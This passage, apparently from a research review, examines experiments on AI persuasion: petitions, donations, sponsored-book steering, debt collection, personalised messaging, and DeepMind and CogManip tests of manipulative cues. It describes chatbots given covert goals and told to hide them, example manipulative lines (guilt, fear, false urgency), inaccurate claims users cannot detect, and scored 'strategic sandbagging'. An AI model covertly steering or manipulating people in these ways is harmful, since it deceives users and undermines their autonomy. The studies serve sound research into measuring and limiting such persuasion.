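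This is stronger evidence than the earlier British experiments offered, because the same pattern appeared among people and among machines. But nobody randomised the number of claims. The restriction changed speed, length and the number of claims together, and a long message that arrives instantly may also leave the reader less chance to think of objections. Even if the claims cause the persuasion, it isn't clear how. Each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that suits a particular person, or people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing the claims. The last mechanism would be much closer to manipulation than the first.

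*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested this more directly by having GPT-4 argue against a conspiracy theory that each participant believed, changing one feature of the chatbot at a time. The ordinary version lowered belief by 10.9 points, while a version that had to persuade without evidence or reasoning lowered it by 3.8. Presenting the exchange as a debate, or telling the chatbot to inform rather than persuade, made no detectable difference. In a second experiment, with GPT-5.2, a single tailored message had about 79% of the effect of a whole conversation.

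The ban covered reasoning as well as evidence, so the result supports a role for arguments in general more than for facts in particular. Chen, Kalla and Le objected that a similar ban may make a model worse at conversation, and the same objection applies here.

Costello and colleagues tested a concise version of the chatbot that wrote half as many words and made a third fewer claims, 17.7 per conversation instead of 26.2. It still lowered belief by 13.8 points. This is weak evidence against an effect of claim density, because the experiment could reliably detect only differences of 6 or 7 points between versions. If doubling the number of claims adds 2.6 points, making a third fewer should reduce the effect by only about 1.5 points, which the experiment could easily have missed.

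Wording may also explain the AI's lead. Liu and colleagues found that Claude used more words of total certainty, such as "completely", than human persuaders did, and that this partly accounted for its lead in the quiz. But in the contests with debaters and canvassers, the AI used fewer such words than people did, and adjusting for them did not reduce its lead.

Newer models may make more claims without special encouragement. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested a newer model using the persuasion prompt and 60 of the issues from the earlier British experiments. The newer model averaged 2.0 claims per message, compared with 0.7 for the older models.

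### What participants noticed

Participants mostly could not tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, which makes a large number of claims more worrying. Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants whether their partner had lied or made things up, and the answers were almost unrelated to the share of that partner's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). Inaccurate claims were associated just as strongly as accurate ones with a feeling of having learned a lot, and with about as much change of opinion.

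The quiz takers who learned to distrust Claude seem to contradict this, but they could see that the chatbot was wrong when they were sure of the answer to a trivia question. Someone hearing a statistic about housing policy for the first time has nothing to compare it with.

The researchers also did not tell participants whether their partner was a person or an AI. Knowing might have made them more careful, but the evidence on disclosure is mixed. In *Just the Facts*, the effect was 9.1 points when people were warned that the AI would try to change their minds and 10.9 when they were not, but the true reduction could plausibly be anything from none to more than half. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* found that disclosing persuasive intent reduced persuasion on policy issues.

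### Signing petitions

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues moved from studying opinions to studying actions in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026). They ran two preregistered experiments in Britain, with 17,950 responses from 14,779 people. Participants talked to a chatbot about a cause with a real petition, such as protecting trees or scrapping the two-child limit on benefits. The researchers instructed the chatbot to get them to sign without revealing that aim. Afterwards a window opened where participants could sign with their own name and email address, and the signature went to the petition site. A control group talked to the chatbot about something unrelated and had the same chance to sign.

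The conversations raised signing by as much as 19.7 percentage points, but the researchers found no evidence that larger effects on attitudes were associated with larger effects on behaviour. Supplying information again helped change attitudes, but they found no sign that it helped produce action.

The conversation that changes attitudes most may not be the one that gets most people to act. Suppose, as an invented example, that half the participants rate the tree petition 7 out of 7 and the other half rate it 2. A fact-heavy conversation moves the second half from 2 to 4, which is a big change in attitude, but people at 4 are still neutral and none of them sign. In a different conversation, the first half learn how few signatures the petition still needs. Their ratings can't rise above 7, but many of them sign. The first conversation would look far more effective in a survey, though the campaign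 would much prefer the second. Political organisers call changing people's attitudes "persuading" and getting existing supporters to act "mobilising".

In the second experiment, the researchers tried eight strategies for producing action. These included stirring up moral outrage, leading participants through a series of small commitments, asking them to imagine regretting that they had done nothing, and explaining what a single signature can achieve. All eight led to more action than the strategy that had been best at changing attitudes, and the differences between them were small. Several of these strategies are close to manipulative cues, but they had no clear advantage over explaining what a signature does, which is mildly reassuring.

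Participants were being paid, and the petition window appeared straight after the conversation and took a few seconds to sign. The effect is probably smaller on people who would have to find the petition themselves. The researchers warn that their results may not extend to more demanding behaviour, such as getting vaccinated.

### Donations to Save the Children

The fourth contest with human persuaders used real money. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, one of the strategies that had worked for petitions.

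Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by 21.3 percentage points of the bonus, or about 21p per person, while the canvassers raised them by 6.6 points. The gap of 14.7 points is well established, with an interval from 11.3 to 18.1. More people gave something after talking to the AI, and those who gave also gave larger amounts.

The AI had the benefit of a strategy chosen from earlier research, and the canvassers were again typing instead of talking. The money was also a bonus participants had just received, which is easier to give away than a monthly payment from a bank account. So the experiment shows that the AI's lead extends to persuading people to give away small sums in a text chat, but not that a charity could replace its street fundraisers.

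### Months later

In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed the participants again, in a follow-up that was not preregistered. In the policy experiments, 2,782 people rated their issues a second time, a median of ten months after the conversation. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9, with an interval from 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, and the remaining effect could be zero.

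About one seventh of the effect therefore survived, which counts against the suspicion that participants had only been telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. The AI's lead over human experts fell from five or six points on the day to 1.5 points most of a year later. The immediate lead matters more for a vote held the next morning, and the later one matters more for lasting changes in public opinion.

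Participants in the donation experiment received a fresh £1 about four and a half months after their conversation. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they donated. This matters less to a charity, which already has the first donation, than to a political party that needs supporters to stay persuaded until polling day.

### Choosing and buying products

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested whether a shopping chatbot can steer people towards sponsored products. The study asked 2,012 regular eBook readers to choose one book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495. The software marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so they were no better or worse than the rest on average, and people choosing at random would pick one about 20% of the time. Depending on the group, participants used an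 ordinary search page or one of five language models.

| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
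| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually promoted. Participants who noticed no promotion scored zero.

Moving shopping into a chat window made little difference by itself. The effect came from the instruction to persuade. The labels that regulators rely on for ordinary advertising barely weakened that effect, and the drop from 61.2% to 55.5% could be due to chance.

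The chatbots rarely told outright lies. They praised the sponsored books so often that praise did not predict which conversations succeeded. The best predictors of success were adding caveats to the other books and describing them flatly. A customer who reads each description separately would find little to object to. The models chose these tactics themselves in response to each customer, so the link with success may not be causal.

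Salvi and colleagues then offered participants a dollar in place of the book. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no clear difference between groups, and the researchers infer that the chatbots had produced real conviction. That inference seems too strong, because the average book cost $7.40 and roughly two thirds of participants still preferred the dollar, so most did not much want the book they had picked. The chatbots changed which book people chose without making them value it more. When participants learned which books had been sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups with a persuading chatbot and by about 1 point in the search group.

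Unlike the participants in that experiment, the shoppers studied in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) spent their own money. The paper reports randomised trials on a large international shopping platform in 2023 and 2024. A chatbot that answered questions before a purchase raised sales by 16.3%. More people bought something, but the average basket did not grow. Returns did not rise and ratings did not fall. Across the platform's AI tools, the gains were largest among inexperienced customers.

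These shoppers would otherwise have had no live help, so much of the gain may have come from product information, such as whether a cable fits their phone. Fang and colleagues say they cannot separate the effect of information from that of persuasion. Three of the five authors worked for the platform or advised it during the trials.

The only direct comparison between current models and human sales staff comes from a company that sells sales chatbots. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports that on 20 websites with staffed chat, 11.26% of visitors who engaged with the company's AI went on to buy or book, compared with 11.20% for the staff. The paper deserves caution both because a company that sells such chatbots published it and because its revenue figures subtract refunds up to 30 October 2026, although the paper is dated that same month.

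### Collecting debts

All these actions were cheap or pleasant. Repaying an overdue loan is neither, and an AI was worse than people at getting borrowers to do it. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied a Chinese lender that phones borrowers who miss a payment. The lender randomly assigned some borrowers to AI callers for the first five days and others to human callers from the start. By the fifth day, the AI callers had collected 12 percentage points less of the overdue balance than the human callers.

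The AI was an older system, which the lender was still upgrading in 2021, and it spoke by telephone instead of writing. Current models would surely hold a better conversation. But fluency may not explain why borrowers were less likely to promise an AI that they would pay, or why those who did promise were less likely to keep their word. Choi and colleagues suggest that people may not feel bound by a promise to a machine. They also cite a 2019 experiment by Luo and colleagues, in which an AI caller sold loan renewals as well as skilled staff did. When the caller began by saying that it was an AI, its success rate fell by about 80%.

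Human callers took over the AI's cases on the sixth day and soon recovered most of the shortfall, but nearly 1% of the initial overdue balance was still missing a year later. Borrowers whom the AI had called first were also 1 to 2 percentage points more likely to pay late in each of the next twelve months.

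## Experiments on tailoring messages to the individual

Language models make it easy to write a different message for every person, and much of the worry about AI persuasion is based on the assumption that such messages work better than generic ones. Experiments testing this have had conflicting results, partly because researchers use "personalisation" to mean at least four different things.

An operator can tailor a chatbot's messages in several ways, and a gain in persuasion from one does not imply a gain from the others. Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot is trying to sell an iron supplement to a tired customer. The operator could put demographic data in the prompt, such as her age, education and postcode. It could use trait matching, for example by finding out that she is an extravert and having the model write about having energy for parties. It could give the model no information about her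 in advance and let it respond to what she says, for example that tablets upset her stomach. Or it could give the model a memory of earlier conversations, including her complaint about the price three weeks ago.

### Matching advertisements to personality

In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) tested trait matching in seven small studies with 1,788 participants in total. GPT-3 or ChatGPT wrote the messages from one-line prompts, such as a request for an iPhone advertisement for "someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic". Participants rated the messages and filled in questionnaires about their personality or values. In 20 of 33 tests, people clearly preferred messages that suited them. Matching worked fairly reliably for extraversion and openness, but not for agreeableness.

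Most of these tests compared a message that suited the person with one that suited someone else. An introvert may prefer an advertisement about quiet evenings to one about parties, but like it no more than a generic one. Only the last study, with 297 people, included generic advertisements. ChatGPT wrote each person advertisements for a weekend in Rome and for Nike trainers, tailored to that person's most pronounced trait. People rated the tailored Rome advertisement 0.24 points higher than the generic one on a seven-point scale, and said they would pay $58 more for the trip. For the trainers, the gains were 0.11 points and $1.85, which could be due to chance.

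The researchers also had better profiles than most advertisers, because participants had answered 30 questions about their personality. In one study, each extra standard deviation of extraversion was associated with a willingness to pay $33 more for an iPhone shown in the extraverted advertisement. Predictions of extraversion from Facebook Likes correlate at only 0.40 with questionnaire scores, so someone predicted to be one standard deviation above average scores, on average, only 0.40 standard deviations above it on the questionnaire. This reduces the expected gain to 0.40 × $33, or about $13. Both amounts are based on hypothetical payments. In a later study, where each person saw only one version of the advertisement, matching had no detectable effect on what people said they would pay.

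*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) reports four studies of trait matching in politics. In each, between 440 and 804 British participants rated the persuasiveness of ten political advertisements on a five-point scale. Two studies used real Facebook advertisements, which a language model had scored for their appeal to people high in openness. For each standard deviation of mismatch between the advertisement's score and the reader's, the rating fell by 0.07 or 0.08 points. The other two studies used versions that GPT-3 or ChatGPT had rewritten for people high or low in openness. The same mismatch lowered ratings by 0.01 points for the GPT-3 versions, which could be chance, and by 0.03 points for the ChatGPT versions.

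Simchon and colleagues argue that small effects add up, and estimate that matching would persuade an extra 2,490 people in every 100,000. But they count a person as persuaded if their rating of the advertisement passes the midpoint of the scale, and they did not measure whether anyone's political views changed. To defend using such ratings, they cite a meta-analysis in which the ratings correlated at 0.41 with attitudes or intentions, which leaves more than 80% of the variation in those outcomes unexplained. Hölbling and colleagues warn that rated effectiveness may overstate persuasion. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments on charitable giving in which a chatbot's emotional language and personality affected people's trust and empathy without consistently changing what they gave.

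### Demographic data in the prompt

*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) measured attitudes directly and included generic messages. Most of the 8,587 American participants read a message of about 200 words, written by GPT-4, in favour of one of four political positions. The tailored messages drew on between one and nine facts the reader had reported, such as age, occupation and party. A third kind drew on false facts, so a young Democrat might receive a message written for an elderly Republican. The control group read nothing.

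| Issue | Generic message | Accurate profile | False profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.4 pp | 8.0 pp | 8.0 pp |
| Sanctions on China | 11.9 pp | 7.3 pp | 4.2 pp |
| Support for NATO | 8.4 pp | 5.6 pp | 1.0 pp |
| Renewable energy | 1.1 pp | 0.4 pp | 0.1 pp |
| Weighted average | 6.2 pp | 4.8 pp | 3.1 pp |

Messages about China and NATO were less persuasive when based on an accurate profile of the reader than when generic. Giving GPT-4 more facts about the reader made no clear difference to how persuasive its messages were.

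Whether tailoring appears to help depends on the comparison. On average, messages based on the accurate profile scored 1.7 points higher than those based on the false one, but 1.4 points lower than the generic message. Both differences could be due to chance, but a researcher who made only the first comparison, as Matz and colleagues mostly did, would have judged tailoring much more favorably. There is stronger evidence that messages based on the false profile were half as effective as those that used no profile.

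Teeny and Matz replied in a letter that GPT-4 had hardly personalised the messages, and that simple demographics should not be expected to work as well as psychological traits. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, accept the first point but reject the second, because party, age and race strongly shape political attitudes, and because campaigns have these data but rarely have personality scores.

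Participants had described themselves, so inaccurate profiles cannot explain the result. GPT-4 may instead have misjudged what persuades people with those profiles. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that it may have written for a stereotype, as if all Democrats thought alike. Tappin and colleagues found a clear benefit from targeting by a single characteristic, but they had tested their videos beforehand and did not have to guess what would persuade people.

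In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) tested personalised charity appeals with real donations. In two experiments, with 658 and 642 people, each participant read six short posts for cancer charities and divided a 10-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. Some posts were tailored to the reader's age group, gender, politics and religiosity, and others to somebody else's. They found a gain from accurate personalisation only in the second experiment and a penalty for false personalisation only in the first. Because all six posts drew on the same ten cents, a tailored post could take money from the others without increasing the total donated.

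### Personal data in live debates

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) contains the result that people most often cite in favour of personalisation. The researchers had 900 Americans debate GPT-4 or another person online for ten minutes. Half the opponents received six facts about the participant, including age, education and political affiliation. Participants had 81% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent after debating GPT-4 with these facts than after debating a human without them.

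That figure combines the effect of debating an AI with the effect of the personal data. GPT-4 without the data also raised the odds, by 22%, though this could be chance. Dividing the unrounded figures, 1.812 by 1.219, gives 1.49, so adding the data raised the odds by about 49% compared with GPT-4 without it. Each version of GPT-4 took part in only 150 debates, and the P-value for the difference between them was 0.04. The implied 95% interval, roughly 2% to 117%, is too wide to support the paper's claim that personalised GPT-4 "strongly outperforms" the ordinary version.

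Both Salvi and colleagues and Hackenburg and Margetts used GPT-4 and facts that participants had reported themselves, so neither the model nor the accuracy of the profile explains why their results differ. Tailoring might work better in conversation than in a fixed message, although personal data added only 0.4 percentage points in the large British experiments, which also used live conversations.

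The debate format is another possible explanation. GPT-4 wrote only one or two sentences at each stage, so it could not make every argument, and Salvi and colleagues suspect that the personal data changed which issues it raised. A 200-word message has room for several arguments, one of which may suit the reader even without personalisation. The outcome was also unusual. Participants argued for a randomly assigned side, and in every group except the one facing personalised GPT-4, they tended to end up more attached to that side. Personalised GPT-4 may therefore have succeeded partly by keeping participants from persuading themselves.

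Chance is a simpler explanation. With 150 people in each group, an experiment can reliably detect only differences of about a third of a standard deviation or more. If the true difference is smaller, the experiment will usually miss it, and when it does detect it, its estimate will be too large.

### Responding to what a person says

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared tailoring with conversation in the same experiments. GPT-4 argued against participants' views on immigration (1,862 Americans) and on whether teachers' political views belong in the classroom (1,819 Americans). Participants received a generic message, a message tailored to their survey answers, a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 argued its case, or a six-turn "motivational interview", a therapy technique meant to draw out people's own reasons for changing instead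 of giving them new ones.

Most versions moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 points. The tailored message and the persuasive conversation did about as well as the generic message, and the motivational interview was often the weakest. This seems to conflict with the British finding that a conversation with GPT-4.5 moved opinion by 3.6 points more than a fixed message did. But the British conversations lasted nine minutes on average, while Argyle and colleagues' lasted a few minutes at most. Argyle and colleagues also analyzed the texts and found that GPT-4 made much the same core arguments in each version.

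Conversation may help mainly by giving the model time to present more evidence, which would fit both results. Neither study tested this. A test would need to compare a conversation with a fixed message containing the same number of arguments, so that only the model's ability to respond differed.

Argyle and colleagues could reliably detect differences of about 1.5 to 2 points or more between versions. If a generic message moves attitudes by 3 points, tailoring would have to make it at least 50% more effective for the study to detect the difference. Their result rules out a large benefit from tailoring, but a small one is still quite possible.

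### Tailoring the style or the argument

A newer experiment, *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), separates how a chatbot writes from what it argues. Rahman, Cowan and Desai asked 240 American investors to rank three anonymised drug companies, discuss them with GPT-5.4 and rank them again. The model either wrote in a neutral style or matched its tone and punctuation to the participant's personality. Separately, it either argued in general terms or tied every argument to details of the participant's life, such as their job, income or household.

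Among people who heard arguments about their own lives, 59% changed their ranking, compared with 35% of the others. When the style was matched, 53% changed their ranking, compared with 41% when it was not. This difference could be due to chance after correction for the number of tests, but the study was too small to rule out a modest benefit from matching style.

The result again depended on the outcome measure. Participants also rated how likely they were to invest in each company, from 0 to 100. These ratings moved towards the AI's ranking by 27.6 points with personal arguments and 27.4 without, so a study that used only these ratings would have found no effect from personalising the arguments.

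Rahman and colleagues told the model to mention personal facts openly, while Hackenburg and Margetts had told GPT-4 to conceal them. This may be why participants in the newer study noticed the tailoring so easily, and it could explain some of the difference in results. Opinions about three similar companies are also easier to change than opinions about NATO.

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) argues that personalisation is not manipulative in itself, and that fitting a rational argument to the listener can even be a responsibility. But in Rahman and colleagues' experiment, the software fixed the ranking in advance without regard to the participant, and the model would have used the same job and income to defend any of the six possible rankings. An investor told that a steady company suits someone her age can inspect that reason, but she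 cannot see that the chatbot would have found an equally personal reason for the opposite advice. Participants said they felt more influenced, but did not rate the AI as more correct or trustworthy.

### Memory over several days

In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version remembered earlier conversations, another had a summary of a long survey the person had completed, and a third had neither. People felt closer to the chatbot and found it more useful as the days went by, by about the same amount in all three groups.

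On the first day, people in both personalised groups were less inclined to follow the chatbot's advice. This may be because the personalised versions had different system prompts. Memory cannot have caused it, because the chatbot had nothing to remember yet. The survey group's gap then shrank by about 0.05 points a day, from 0.39 on the first day to roughly 0.19 on the fifth.

Memory may still help a persuader indirectly. The amount people revealed about themselves grew faster with the chatbot that remembered them. In a separate task at the end, they also accepted slightly more of its plausible suggestions, though no more of its impossible ones. Both results come from exploratory analyses that did not correct for the number of tests. The study lasted only five days and its chatbot gave advice rather than arguing for a position, so the study doesn't show whether memory makes a model better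 at changing someone's views over weeks.

Some researchers are already designing systems for that purpose. *MERIT* (2026) describes an agent for conversations with the same user over several years. The agent keeps a record, much like a persuasion profile, of the user's current trust and receptiveness, which strategies have worked, and what concessions the two sides have made.

### Detecting and using a small gain

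Many of these disagreements shrink once one considers how many people it takes to detect a small difference. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two equal groups, a common approximation is

people per group = 16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

If attitudes have a standard deviation of 25 points, an experiment needs 100 people per group to detect a difference of 10 points, 2,500 for 2 points and 62,500 for 0.4 points. If accounting for people's starting views reduces the relevant standard deviation to 15, the last figure falls to 22,500, still far more than most of these studies had.

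The P-value that Hackenburg and Margetts report implies that messages tailored to an accurate profile could have been anywhere from about 3.6 points less persuasive to 0.9 points more persuasive than a generic message. A true gain of 0.4 points would fit both their data and Argyle and colleagues' data. The evidence on political attitudes is therefore more consistent than the papers' conclusions suggest. It suggests that the benefit of using demographic data is usually small and may be zero.

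Even a small benefit could be worth having. Suppose a generic message wins over 2% of the voters who read it, and tailoring makes it 5% more effective, so that it wins over 2.1%. Among a million readers, that is 1,000 extra votes, enough to decide some close elections. A campaign would need an experiment with more than 300,000 people in each group to confirm this gain. It could win the same 1,000 votes by showing the generic message to another 50,000 people, so tailoring is worthwhile only if it costs less than reaching those extra people.

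Writing tailored messages with a language model costs almost no money, but the campaign also needs accurate data about the recipients. If a wrong profile halves a message's effect, as it did on average for Hackenburg and Margetts, the entire gain from tailoring disappears once about 9% of the profiles are wrong.

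## Tests for manipulative tactics, with real and simulated people

Most of the experiments so far measured how much people's views or choices changed, but not how often the chatbot used unfair means to change them. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured both. In nine experiments, 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India either talked to Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from late 2025, or read information cards.

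### Google DeepMind's experiments

Each participant considered one of three topics. In the policy experiments, they rated a proposal, such as letting the police use live facial recognition. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum ($1,000 in the US) between a steady fund and a risky one. In health, they rated two invented supplements, such as a sleeping tablet that works within 20 minutes but often leaves people groggy the next morning, and a slower one with few side effects.

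Akbulut and colleagues had one group talk to a version of Gemini whose system prompt gave it a covert goal, such as winning support for facial recognition, and told it to use particular manipulative cues. A second group's version also had a covert goal, but it had no instruction to manipulate and was told not to deceive anyone or invent information. A control group read cards that favoured one option. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro had also given a chatbot a covert goal, selling sponsored books, but Akbulut and colleagues looked for a fixed list of eight cues, which they chose with help from outside experts.

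| Cue | Invented example from a pharmacy's chatbot |
|---|---|
| Appeal to guilt | "Your children deserve a mother with some energy." |
| Appeal to fear | "Tiredness like yours usually ends in heart trouble." |
| Othering and maligning | "Only snobs look down on supplements." |
| Doubt in one's environment | "Doctors won't tell you the truth about iron." |
| Doubt in one's own perception | "You think you slept well, but you can't really judge that." |
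| False promise | "You'll feel ten years younger by Friday." |
| Social conformity pressure | "All the other parents at the school take it." |
| False urgency or scarcity | "This is the last box", when the storeroom is full. |

A second language model searched the policy conversations for these cues. It found at least one in 30.3% of Gemini's replies when the prompt asked for them, and in 8.8% when Gemini had only the covert goal. Fear, othering and guilt were the most common. The lower figure is more relevant to an operator who sets a sales target without meaning to manipulate anyone. It isn't an estimate for ordinary chatbots, which usually have no covert goal.

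After the conversation, participants gave their view again and could act on it, for instance by donating part of their bonus to a campaign group or spending it on a trial of a supplement. The groups, funds and supplements were all fictitious, and the researchers told participants this afterwards.

| Subject and outcome | Cards | Covert goal only | Told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
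| Policy: donated bonus money | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: switched sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: invested bonus money | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: switched sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: spent bonus money on a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The "switched sides" rows cover only people who started on the opposite side from the model or the cards. The paper reports these results as odds ratios, so the rise from 35% to 65% in finance appears as 3.44.

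Gemini was most effective in finance and least effective in health, where the version with only a covert goal did no better than the cards. This may be partly because the health cards, written as reviews from a focus group, were unusually good and got 46% of people to switch without any AI. Participants also thought less of Gemini in health, rating the version without manipulation instructions 2.8 out of 5 for being knowledgeable, compared with 4.3 in policy. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that safety training on medical subjects made Gemini stick closely to the facts in its prompt and repeat itself.

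The money results are weaker than the results on beliefs. Only the increase in finance was statistically significant, and there people invested in the mix of funds they had settled on, even if Gemini had argued against it. The extra investment therefore shows that people were more willing to act on their decision after talking to Gemini, not that they did what Gemini had argued for.

Participants in India also differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. On policy and health, they were more likely to commit to an action even though their existing beliefs strengthened less often. A developer that tested a model only on Americans would miss these differences.

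### More cues without more success

In the policy experiments, the share of replies containing a manipulative cue more than tripled when Gemini was instructed to manipulate, but the share of people who switched sides rose only from 46% to 49%, which could be due to chance. If the cues had accounted for most of the persuasion, the difference would probably have been much bigger. Gemini had the same case to argue with or without the instruction, and its arguments may have mattered more than the cues.

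Some cues may also put people off. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt tended to produce less change, while those that maligned an opposing group or cast doubt on people's sources of information tended to produce more. These correlations are hard to interpret because a chatbot may appeal to guilt only when someone is already resisting, and the researchers did not correct for the number of correlations they examined.

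Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the frequency of cues does not reliably predict success, but their evidence is mainly about policy. They did not count cues in the health and finance conversations because they had checked the judge only on policy. In health, the instruction to manipulate raised switching from 41% to 55%. In finance, it raised the share of people whose existing preference became much stronger from 42% to 49%. Neither increase looks like chance. More cues may well have helped in those conversations, but this can't be checked without counts.

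### Checking the judge against people

The judge's figures depend on how well it recognises a cue. The researchers first tested it on clear examples that two to five professors had labelled. It was right 94.8% of the time, and 92.8% of the cues it flagged were present.

They then built a harder set from replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, so it contained many borderline cases and no obviously innocent ones. Two people labelled each reply. The judge matched the human labels only 57.3% of the time, and people disagreed with about three in ten of its flags.

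Experts also labelled a small sample of the hard cases. Their agreement was 0.15 with the judge and −0.05 with the lay annotators, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Akbulut and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge has learned a more stable idea of manipulation than lay people have. That seems generous, since 0.15 is also close to chance. It is at least as likely that the hard cases have no settled answer. For example, whether a warning about facial recognition exaggerates a real danger depends partly on how dangerous one thinks the technology is.

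The gap between 30.3% and 8.8% is therefore more trustworthy than either figure alone, because the same judge, with the same habits, produced both.

### Benchmarks without human participants

Benchmarks avoid the need for slow, expensive experiments with thousands of people by testing models on a fixed set of tasks. The simplest ones, such as DarkBench (2025), send the model one message and examine one reply. Akbulut and colleagues describe DarkBench as a test for manipulative design patterns such as sycophancy and tactics for keeping users talking. A single reply cannot show a tactic that develops over a conversation, so newer benchmarks have another language model play the user.

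*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 scenarios of this kind, mostly written with the help of a language model. In one, a person about to retire, who cannot afford to lose any money, asks whether to put their pension into bank deposits or something with a higher return. GPT-4o played the user, and each of 13 models played the assistant for four turns in every scenario, making 13,000 conversations.

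Another copy of GPT-4o then scored each conversation from 0 to 10 on 15 strategies. Six distort information: fabrication, fake authority, doubling down on errors, denying facts, obfuscation and blaming the user's perspective. Five target the user's emotions: agreeing with the user's mistakes, flattery, false urgency, encouraging dependence and emotional blackmail. The other four are bluffing, feints, tactical deception and "strategic sandbagging", which here means posing as neutral or less capable while steering the user.

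Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged more than 30 points out of 150, clearly above the other nine models. Those four are among the most capable models tested, but GPT-5.4 is about as capable and scored lower, so manipulation does not simply increase with ability. No model doubled down on an error or flatly denied a fact the user had stated.

The benchmark measures how far a model will go along with an operator who wants to steer users. The prompt gave the assistant a hidden target, listed the user's weaknesses and told it never to mention the target, so the scores do not show that the models manipulate people of their own accord. The scoring was also strict, as Yue and colleagues told the judge that even one unnecessary sympathetic sentence could count as manipulation and that it should not give zeros lightly.

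The researchers checked the judge against 14 human annotators on 1,680 conversations. The annotators used the scale so differently that the researchers first had to adjust for each person's scoring habits. After this adjustment, the judge's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.46, so the two shared only about a fifth of their variation.

Yue and colleagues also report that higher manipulation scores went with much lower resistance from the simulated user (a correlation of −0.89). This is weak evidence about how real people respond, because the simulated user had instructions to waver 30–60% of the time whenever the assistant touched on a weakness, and the same judge scored both manipulation and resistance.

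A more informative experiment changed only the assistant's instructions. When the researchers told DeepSeek-V3.2 to be objective and respect the user's autonomy, its score for encouraging dependence fell by 1.4 points and its score for emotional blackmail by 1.0. When they told it to push for a particular outcome, the two scores rose by 0.7 and 0.4. Neither instruction had much effect on how well users resisted GPT-5.4. Oddly, the instruction to be objective also raised DeepSeek's score for strategic sandbagging, perhaps because the judge had trouble telling real neutrality from feigned neutrality.

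### Models that persuade other models

Some tests measure whether models succeed in manipulating simulated people, as well as which tactics they use. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, tested whether ten models could change the opinion of another language model that played a voter. They succeeded in 82.2% to 98.8% of attempts, where any movement in the intended direction counted as success. In a separate test, they tried to manipulate how the target voted and succeeded in 65.3% to 94.4% of attempts.

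No experiment with people has produced success rates close to 98.8%. The two tests also ranked the persuaders differently. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.8 had the lowest success rate at changing opinions and the highest at changing votes.

The report contains good evidence that the rates depend heavily on the target. Liu and colleagues think models give in easily because their training rewards them for pleasing users. To correct this, they trained two small Qwen models on 9,566 records of human behaviour, with added reasoning about how people resist persuasion, and then rewarded them for holding their position. Afterwards, persuaders moved the smaller model's opinions by 62% less on average, and the larger one's by 49% less. Anyone who used the retrained models as targets would have concluded that the same persuaders were about half as dangerous.

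### Do simulated people change their minds like real ones?

Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, tested this using real changes of mind recorded on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their view, they mark it with a delta symbol. The researchers collected 3,016 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had earned a delta. Eight models then played the original poster and judged whether each reply had changed their view.

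Half the replies had succeeded, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The best model, GPT-5.5, was right 59% of the time, and the worst, GPT-4o-mini, 54%. Their Cohen's kappa scores, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, were 0.178 and 0.079.

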